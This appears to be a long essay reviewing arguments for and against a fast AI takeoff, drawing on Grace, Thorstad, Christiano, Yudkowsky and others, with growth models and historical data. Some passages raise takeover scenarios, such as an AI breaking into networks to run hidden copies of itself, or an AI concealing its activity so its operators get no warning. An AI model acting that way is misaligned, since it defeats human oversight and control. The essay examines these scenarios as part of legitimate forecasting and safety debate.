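In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022), who founded the research group AI Impacts, uses two imaginary people to argue that power comes largely from society. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his. Grace concludes that a machine with the intelligence of one human and nothing else could do "nearly nothing".

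She then applies this to machines slightly smarter than humans. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of the time. She estimates that someone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons than a whole society could is off by a factor of about 100,000.

The obvious reply is that a developer can run many copies of an AI. One reader of Patel's essay observes that an AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share the numbers that encode what it has learned. Another, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines thousands of near-identical copies that combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. If the copies also think 30 times as fast as we do, each can do a month of human thinking in a day.

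This reply answers the claim that one mind can't do the work of a society. Grace largely accepts the reply, and guesses that AI systems will beat humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. The reply works less well against the point about tools. Most people on the Manhattan Project were building and running enormous plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and extra copies of a physicist would not have done that work. Copies also don't automatically get legal rights, bank accounts or anyone's trust. Patel's automated firms would have these things if their owners and the law provided them, so his argument is more about how the economy would be transformed than about whether it will be.

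### Humans and chimpanzees

Believers often answer such arguments by comparing humans with chimpanzees. As *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* puts it before questioning the comparison, humans are a bit like chimps but substantially smarter, and the future of chimps now depends on us. Yudkowsky used the comparison in 2017 against the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Our brains are only about three times as large as chimps' brains. If such a modest difference gave us so much power, a machine that surpassed us by a similar margin might dominate us as completely.

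Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the decisive differences between chimps and humans were steps from zero to one. Humans have symbolic language that can represent complex concepts and technology that each generation improves on, while chimps have neither. An AI could have better theories and machines than ours, but nobody can repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Vinding adds that the big change came long after our ancestors split from those of chimps. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but no culture to teach it to them. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar point. They credit the scientific revolution with raising world output about 10,000-fold, and people achieved this with the same brains hunter-gatherers had.

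Vinding also uses this to deny that advanced AI must be incomprehensible to us. He quotes Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, so we can work out a good deal about minds more capable than our own. Naam, for example, notes that we already know from physics the limits on a computer built around a star.

This is a good account of human history, but it helps the sceptic less than Vinding suggests. A chimp could not have listed language among the steps it had yet to take, so we should be careful about saying that no such steps remain. If people came to dominate because they are unusually good at passing on what they learn, an obvious candidate for another such step is machines, which may do it far better. A child needs about 20 years to absorb a modern education, and what one person knows dies with them, whereas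 a copy of a trained AI starts with everything the original had learned.

The comparison is even weaker as an argument for speed. Humans with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before any of them farmed. To infer a one-year takeoff from this history, we would have to assume that machines could go through a similar cultural development vastly faster than people did, which is the point in dispute.

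### Planning in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in fields like software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it would be much better at running a company or a country. They argue against the scenario in which AI systems with their own long-term goals take control from humanity. Because people would also have powerful AI in that contest, Barak and Edelman compare two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They see little reason to expect the second firm to win by much.

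Barak and Edelman argue that the benefit of thinking harder shrinks as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but its advantage disappears for dates further ahead. Far enough ahead, no forecaster, however clever, can beat the seasonal average. They expect the same in economics and politics, where outcomes depend on huge numbers of people who are hard to predict. An elaborate plan with many branches would then be worth little more than a sensible simple one.

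Barak and Edelman support this with the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who became engineers, doctors or lawyers tended to score higher than men who became chief executives or politicians, although the leaders' jobs paid more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, but the leaders in the data did not.

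Several readers objected to this inference. Suppose that success as a leader depends equally on intelligence, charisma and ambition, and that these traits are unrelated. People whose combined score is three standard deviations above average will then be, on average, only about 1.7 standard deviations above average on each trait. Their average IQ will be about 126, far short of the top 0.1%, even though every extra point of IQ helps them. The Swedish scores are what we would expect if intelligence is one of several things that matter. We also can't infer from them how an AI far more intelligent than any of the men tested would do.

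The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy disputed the use of chaos theory. The systems it describes best, such as the weather, fluctuate within fixed bounds, so a forecaster eventually does no better than the long-run average. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters here, and have kept growing for centuries. An agent that steadily accumulates both doesn't need to foresee every event on the way. Barak replied that a simple rule already predicts the steady part of such a trend well, while the complicated part is mostly noise in the long run. He may well be right about prediction, but Kosoy's agent benefits by owning more of what grows, and doesn't have to predict the trend better than anyone else.

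Another commenter pointed out that an AI with no advantage at long plans would choose short ones. For example, it could break into computer networks and run hidden copies of itself on them, using only the engineering skill that Barak and Edelman expect it to have. Barak and Edelman answer that people with similar AI tools could make their systems much harder to break into. Neither side can show in advance whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

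Barak and Edelman also expected long tasks to be difficult to train for. If each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, a system completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. It completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. The rise from four-minute to 12-hour software tasks suggests that developers have since found ways around part of this problem, but a chief executive's strategy plays out over years.

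Even if Barak and Edelman are right about leadership, most of the case for a fast takeoff still holds. Much of AI development involves writing code and running experiments that people can grade within days, and this is the kind of work where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest. An intelligence explosion depends far more on AI's skill at engineering than on its skill at running a company. They also give a separate reason for doubt, which is that if progress comes mainly from more compute rather than better algorithms, self-improvement mostly means acquiring hardware.

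### What nobody can predict or compute

Some limits apply to any mind. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a tiny mistake about the present soon becomes a large one about the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything. It notes that detailed weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when guessing from the historical climate works better.

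To see how little better data helps, suppose that errors double every day. A forecast then stays useful for this many days:

$$T = \log_2 \frac{\text{largest error we can tolerate}}{\text{error in the first measurement}}$$

Each further day of forecast requires measurements twice as precise. Measurements ten times more precise therefore add about 3.3 days (log₂ 10), and measurements a million times more precise add only about 20. Quantum uncertainty eventually rules out any further gain. Real weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this took exponentially more computing power.

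They don't conclude that intelligence is useless in such systems. We can often predict averages and patterns where we can't predict particular events, and a superintelligence might find patterns we have missed. They also suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. We don't know whether the brain as a whole is chaotic in the relevant sense. Even if it is, a skilled persuader watches how the other person reacts and adjusts.

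*You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that there is a limit to how well any intelligence can play pinball, because no one can predict where the ball will go after about a dozen bounces. One commenter pointed out that professionals keep a ball in play for a very long time without having to predict its path far ahead. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably.

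Feedback makes this possible. An error of one unit that doubles every day grows to about a million units after 20 days without correction. If someone measures the error each day and brings it back to one unit, it never exceeds two. The same commenter gives the example of fusion reactors, in which fast and fairly simple control systems hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay adds that a capable system would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable events.

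Chaos limits an agent that can only observe a system more than one that can keep intervening in it, as a pinball player does with the flippers. But intervening requires access. An AI that can only answer questions cannot make daily corrections to an economy or an epidemic, however well it understands them. The argument from chaos therefore depends on the earlier argument about tools and authority.

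Keith Adams argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, that NP-hard problems limit any intelligence, however great. In the theory of computation, a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. One example is choosing which items to pack in a bag to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. With 50 items there are about a million billion possible selections, and each extra item doubles the number. If a computer had to try them all, making it a million times faster would let it handle only 20 more items.

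His account of the theory is broadly right, and he acknowledges that nobody has proved that fast methods for these problems don't exist. That question, known as P versus NP, is still open. But he overstates the agreement when he writes that all serious people who study it believe there are no such methods. Donald Knuth, an eminent computer scientist, suspects that there are.

The larger difficulty is the inference that because some problems are hard, an AI would be tightly constrained. NP-hardness concerns finding the exact best answer in the worst case. For the bag problem, known methods quickly get within 1% of the best value. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet by 2006 researchers had found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training a network of just three units perfectly is NP-hard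 too, but developers now train networks with billions of units by settling for a good result.

Adams offers cryptography as a model for containing AI, but cryptography needs more than NP-hardness. A code is secure only if it is hard to break in typical cases, and nobody knows how to guarantee that from worst-case hardness alone. Attackers can also steal a password or exploit a software bug. Some problems are too hard for any machine to solve, but there is no evidence that a takeoff requires solving one of them.

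### Does superhuman ability bring a decisive advantage?

Grace accepts that intelligence helps agents gain power, but she doubts that it outweighs everything else. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She sees no reason to assume that a more intelligent agent will eventually overtake one that has more of everything else.

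Grace and Vinding both use chess to answer the objection that humans may be too similar for such comparisons to reveal much. On the standard rating scale, an early beginner has about 300 points, the best human ever reached 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play. The champion would then be more than three times as far from the beginner as from perfect play. Computers also took about four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

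But the smaller gap is enough to decide a match, since a player about 700 points behind can expect to score less than 2%. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and computers used to beat computers alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after 2017, presumably because the humans no longer improved the play. Where agents compete directly, a small further improvement can matter a great deal. It may matter little elsewhere, and Grace gives the example of forks, which may already be 95% as good as a fork can be.

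In chess, both players also start with the same pieces. One commenter on the pinball essay observed that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who was given enough extra stones. Another agreed but replied that people are "actively trying to give the AIs as many stones as they can". Developers and their customers want AI to run software, spend money and manage projects because that makes it more useful. An AI could therefore gain a lot of influence without outwitting anyone. A reader of Barak and Edelman asked how easily an AI that advises a human could end up making the human's decisions.

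People can refuse to hand authority to AI, or take it back later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and holds that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Grace thinks distrust will slow the transfer of authority, since an employer who can't verify what an AI wants has a reason to prefer someone else. She also notes that the income from an AI's work would normally go to its owner. The AI itself would then gain little power from being productive.

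Corporations are a partial precedent for superhuman AI. They are far more capable than any individual, pursue goals that differ from the public's, and seek power. Grace points out that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply to them almost word for word, yet people mostly keep them under control. One can reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to the police. That difference seems important, but it means the danger comes from replacing those people, not from superhuman ability alone.

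How much AI there is matters too. Grace thinks systems only slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The argument from greater intelligence doesn't establish which of these to expect, or how quickly AI would get from the first level to the second.

### Scenarios that need only a few skills

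Most of these objections are about AI systems that seize power. A fast takeoff could happen without that, because it requires only that AI become very good at AI research and that its developers keep giving it compute, which they have strong reasons to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Such an AI wouldn't need political skill or property.

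The objection about tools still applies here in a narrower form. A commenter on the pinball essay warned against betting that AI could never design a dangerous virus, since humans can already design an mRNA vaccine in two days. The commenter added that testing, manufacturing and approving the vaccine may take a year or more. If so, an AI that designed it instantly would save less than 1% of the total time. Grace expects rapid progress where thinking was the main bottleneck, and names medicine as a field where it isn't. AI research depends less on patients and factories than medicine does, but it still needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments.

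## What the history of technology suggests

Nobody can work out from first principles how much physical bottlenecks would slow an AI's work on better AI, but earlier technologies offer some guidance. Sceptics see fairly steady growth, made up of many small advances, and expect AI to improve the same way. People who expect a fast takeoff answer that no earlier technology did the research needed to improve itself.

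### Many small innovations or a few insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the posts as an e-book and describes the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". The two later held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street, and the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, contains short statements of both positions.

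Hanson doubted that a small team could write a program in a basement that soon outcompeted the rest of the world. He compared the idea to the story of Captain Nemo, who invents undersea technology with a handful of helpers. He argued that real innovations are mostly small, come from many places and spread through trade and copying. He counted three great disruptions in human history: whatever first set humans apart (perhaps language), farming, and industry. Each made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster, but the pioneers did not always gain much over everyone else. Early humans displaced their rivals, but farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it did not take over the world, and it needed the rest of northern Europe to build things with.

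They also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the huge stock of facts, routines and strategies in a human head. He said few people would move to a better-planned New York built in the desert, because a city's strength lies in the many people already doing specific things in it. He still held this view years later, when he described intelligence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* as a collection of many tools, most of them specialised.

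Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture. Human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it junk, so the design of the brain must be fairly compact. He guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more big insights, and definitely not a thousand. Chimps have almost the same brain areas as people, yet there is no science in which they outperform people by knowing more about the subject. He also observed that AI projects borrowed little from each other, so a project that worked alone would lose much less than a country that gave up trade.

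The history of language models supports parts of both views. Hanson said machines would somehow have to inherit what is in our heads, and language models do this by training on enormous amounts of human writing. But one fairly simple design, the transformer, can absorb material on almost any subject, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Google researchers published that design in 2017 and rival companies adopted it, so it did not let one system pull ahead.

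Hanson's three cases are a small sample. In the last two, the people who fell behind had the same kind of brain as the pioneers and could copy what they saw. Rivals might find it harder to catch up with an AI that improved itself inside one company. Hanson did give Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance, and he said somebody should be working on it.

### What changes when the researcher improves

In *Hard takeoff* (2008), one of the posts from the original debate, Yudkowsky gave a general reason to distrust past growth rates as a guide to AI progress. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains with roughly constant force, and the brains improved at a roughly steady or accelerating pace. Human brains then stayed much the same while knowledge grew more or less exponentially. In both cases, whatever did the improving hardly changed. Human engineers also produced the growth described by Moore's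 law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if the same curve continued once the computers being improved did the research themselves.

This is a good reason not to extend an old trend line unchanged, but it does not tell us which way the line will bend. Yudkowsky went further and argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. One reader answered with the simplest equation for such feedback:

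$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = e^{mt}$$

Here y is the system's ability and m is the rate at which ability turns into further improvement. Because m can take any value, the equation fits growth of 5% a year as well as 5% an hour, and no special value separates slow growth from fast.

Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could expect an explosion within hours while saying that nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky replied that the human timescale is a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe. But AI development does not start at a random speed. As the same reader pointed out, people do all the early work, and even afterwards the system would still need parts from the human economy for a time. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* made the problem more precise by identifying the key issue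 as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

### Does a weaker version always come first?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the best-known argument that the world would see a powerful AI coming:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one would already transform the world almost as much.
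3. So economic growth will pass through intermediate stages, such as 30% a year, before it reaches anything like 3,000%.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still bring rapid change. He expected it to take years, not months or decades, to get from AI that makes the economy grow by 50% a year to AI that makes it double. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

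Yudkowsky accepted line 1 but thought it proved little. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that a design can contain 95% of a breakthrough and have almost none of its effect. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, produced hardly any power an hour before it became critical, although it was already close. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier AI methods but broke the trend in Go performance. Nobody remembers a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious at all, so its operators would get no warning.

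Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the comparison between chimps and humans shows. Christiano argued that usefulness jumped suddenly from chimps to humans because evolution was not selecting for it. AI developers do try to make useful systems, so he expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the jump shows that a small change to a brain can open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

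Christiano's argument applies best to AI as a product. Companies earn money from each improvement, so they have a reason to sell weaker versions before stronger ones are ready, and they have released a long series of models, most of them somewhat better than the last. The argument applies less well to abilities with a threshold. Research may be one of these, since an AI that still needs a human at one step of every project can go no faster than that human.

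History mostly supports Christiano's prediction about output. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Farming spread and the first cities grew at roughly those times, so the predicted pattern appears to have failed during one of the changes that Hanson compares with the arrival of advanced AI. However, estimates of output so long ago are mostly guesswork.

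### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty, and studied those for which they could find data. Because they started from suspected jumps rather than a random sample, the results are a loose upper limit on how often such trends jump.

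They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the invention counts as a 95-year jump. They called a jump moderate if it was worth at least 10 years and large if it was worth at least 100. A researcher then judged whether the jump was "robust", meaning it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

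They found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, but most came in trends too ragged for a jump to be surprising. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. These are some of them:

| Event | Earlier record | New record | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 13 m tall | 62.5 m tall | Over 1,000 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Shell about 1 mile up | Shell about 25 miles up | 227 |
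| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 2 times as strong as TNT | About 4,500 times as strong as TNT | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 14 hours | 24 minutes | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Worked at about 30 K | Worked at over 90 K | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump of this kind. On average, a trend had one about every thousand years, and such jumps made up 14% of all progress. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that they were more common than she had expected, though still not very common. Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States, for instance, were already falling fast when penicillin came into wide use.

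Many of the jumps are little evidence of changes in power or economic value. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was a commercial failure. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. People pay more attention to overall performance than to single features, and AI developers care a great deal about performance, so this is mild evidence for smooth progress in AI. The study covered only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of 10 years or more.

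Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace suggests that someone following trends in rocket speed could likewise have predicted the jump that missiles brought. An AI that became able to do a whole research project without help might have a similarly abrupt effect, even if each of its skills had improved gradually.

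A low rate of jumps is also weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than it seems, because a takeoff needs a higher rate of growth, not a jump. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had sharp changes in their growth rate, and that in 14 of the 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, for example, improved by 0.41 K a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 K a year after it. She described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking.

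The history of ship sizes shows the risk of extending such curves. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships grew at an increasing rate, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400. But about forty years passed before anyone built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

### Ideas get harder to find

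Thorstad makes the fullest case from history against an intelligence explosion. He starts with the burden of proof. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, so believers in an explosion usually have to assume sustained growth that is faster than exponential. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Hanson's three disruptions arguably make a large acceleration less extraordinary, although three is not many in all of human history.

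Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are warier and swim deeper. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet crop yield growth fell by 15%.

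His most relevant example is Moore's law. Thorstad cites a 2020 calculation by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put vastly more labour and money into the work. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because easy discoveries are scarce whoever is looking for them. He concedes that machines could cope better with one cause of the decline, the growing amount that a researcher has to learn.

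Thorstad uses the same point against Chalmers, whose main evidence for the proportionality thesis was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom suggested that an AI could improve quickly by learning from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this plausible, but a system can make that kind of gain only once.

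But believers in a rapid takeoff can also use the chip data to argue that progress can continue as research gets harder, if each advance adds enough research effort. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so the industry had to double its effort about once for every five doublings in the number of transistors. If a chip with 32 times as many transistors had been able to double the research effort by itself, Moore's law could have continued with no extra people or money.

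Bloom and colleagues' data show that a research staff of fixed size would make slower and slower progress. The data can't show whether AI would enlarge the staff quickly enough to offset the slowdown, because the chips of that period did not do research. Growth models reduce the comparison between these two effects to a single number, the returns exponent.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's next argument is that one slow step can hold back a whole process. Suppose a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. The whole job then speeds up by:

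$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous, the whole job goes only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Thorstad expects hardware to be this kind of bottleneck, since it requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may be another bottleneck if current algorithms are already close to the best possible.

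The formula is correct, but a tenfold speed-up would still be a fast takeoff. If AI would have taken ten years to go from human level to superintelligence at the old pace, it would now take one. The limit also rises steeply as the slow part shrinks, to 20 times when 95% of the work is instantaneous and 100 times when 99% is. A gradual increase in the share of research that AI can do might therefore have little effect for a long time and a very large one near the end. Whether this will happen depends on how much of AI research requires slow physical steps, and we can't learn that from the history of other technologies.

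Thorstad next lists physical limits as an obstacle. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. More tightly packed transistors need more energy and produce more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it already had. Thorstad concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits.

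This is surely true, but "eventually" could come after a takeoff. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible with far less power than a data centre uses. Limits on one technology also don't always stop progress, because people may find another way to do the same thing. Thorstad acknowledges this and replies that growth would at least slow while people looked for one.

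### Does performance keep up with hardware?

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad points out that few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. If intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

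He supports this with a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, people had used exponentially more computing power over time while performance had improved only linearly, which suggests that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power again.

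The survey is good evidence that progress based on computing power gets expensive. It is weaker evidence about how fast ability grows, because that result depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds. A score capped at 100% cannot grow exponentially for long, however useful the last few points are. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, was good enough to start replacing other methods, as Yudkowsky noted in his exchange with Christiano, while the first AlphaFold was not.

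Thorstad invited believers to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had produced a plausible one. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is now a reasonable candidate. By Anthropic's figures, it grew 180-fold in the two years from March 2024. This weakens his claim that performance rises linearly at best, though it doesn't show what the models would have achieved without rapid growth in spending on compute.

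Thorstad's arguments are most convincing against the version of the singularity he attacks, in which machines end up as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Getting that far would take many rounds of improvement, over which small losses in research productivity add up. But he allows that these losses may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Superintelligence in the less demanding sense that forecasters now use may or may not be that close, and past growth rates do not show how far away it is.

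### Continuous but fast

AI takeoff may be fast even if sceptics are right that AI will improve without sudden jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a smooth but very steep curve. An ability that doubles every month grows by only about 2.3% a day, with no jump in the daily figures, but after a year it has grown about 4,000-fold. Davidson notes that in his own model, too, a takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity.

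Smooth technical progress can also look sudden in economic statistics. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose the AI-driven part starts at one ten-thousandth of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 11% in the third, 78% in the fourth and 425% in the fifth. Someone watching only total output would notice little until the third year.

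## Growth models of self-improving AI and their estimates

In growth models of self-improving AI, research gets harder as it advances, but better AI adds research effort. The returns exponent r determines whether progress slows down, stays exponential or grows faster than exponentially. Few people dispute the mathematics, but many disagree about what numbers to use and whether a shortage of compute would stop this feedback loop.

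### The growth equation

Let A be some measure of how good AI is. The usual model makes the rate at which A improves depend on A itself:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{r}$$

The constant k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement. This is Bostrom's relation with effort and recalcitrance both written as powers of A.

To see what r does, compare two doublings in a row. Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2. But A is also twice as large at each corresponding point, so progress is 2^r times as fast. Dividing one by the other gives:

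$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for this doubling}} = \frac{2}{2^{r}} = 2^{1-r}$$

The same ratio applies to every later doubling. If r is 1, all doublings take equally long and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so A keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor. The times then add up to a finite total, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so A in the model reaches infinity on a definite date.

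### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows how economists arrive at r. They start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.41 times as fast (2^0.5). The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3, the percentage by which a fixed team can improve A in a year falls by about 19% each time A doubles. If β is 0.7, it falls by about 38%.

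With a fixed number of human researchers, r in this model is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. But suppose AI can do the research as well as people can, and let A be the AI's computational efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute. A fixed stock of chips C can then run C × A artificial researchers. Putting this in place of L gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1+\lambda-\beta$$

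Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which subtracts β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress runs away. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
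| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |

In the top row, A reaches infinity after 7.7 years. The second doublings in neighbouring rows differ by less than two months, so telling the cases apart early would require very good data.

An r above 1 is not enough for a fast takeoff, because the starting speed also matters. If r is 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency would have to take about two months for efficiency to grow a thousandfold within a year. If r is 0.8, the same growth is possible when the first doubling takes 18 days.

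Nobody knows λ or β for artificial researchers. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a low λ, on the grounds that "loss and repetition" increase as developers put more agents and compute into a problem. Copies of one model may well have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But much duplication among human researchers happens because they work for rival companies or don't read each other's results, and copies working for one company could share everything. The best evidence for β is historical, such as the 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity.

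Economists also use r for a different number, λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Here, λ/β is called the return to research. The borderline is 1 on both definitions, but the values differ. In the table, λ/β is 1.67 in the top row and 0.71 in the bottom row.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

Choosing efficiency for A avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but it also changes what the model describes. Ord remarks that it models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the company gets more and more artificial researchers of the same quality.

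Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. This is a fair point about speed, but even runaway gains in efficiency might not produce AI that surpasses people in every area, as a superintelligence would. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and Ord notes that even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels at tasks whose results nobody can grade cleanly.

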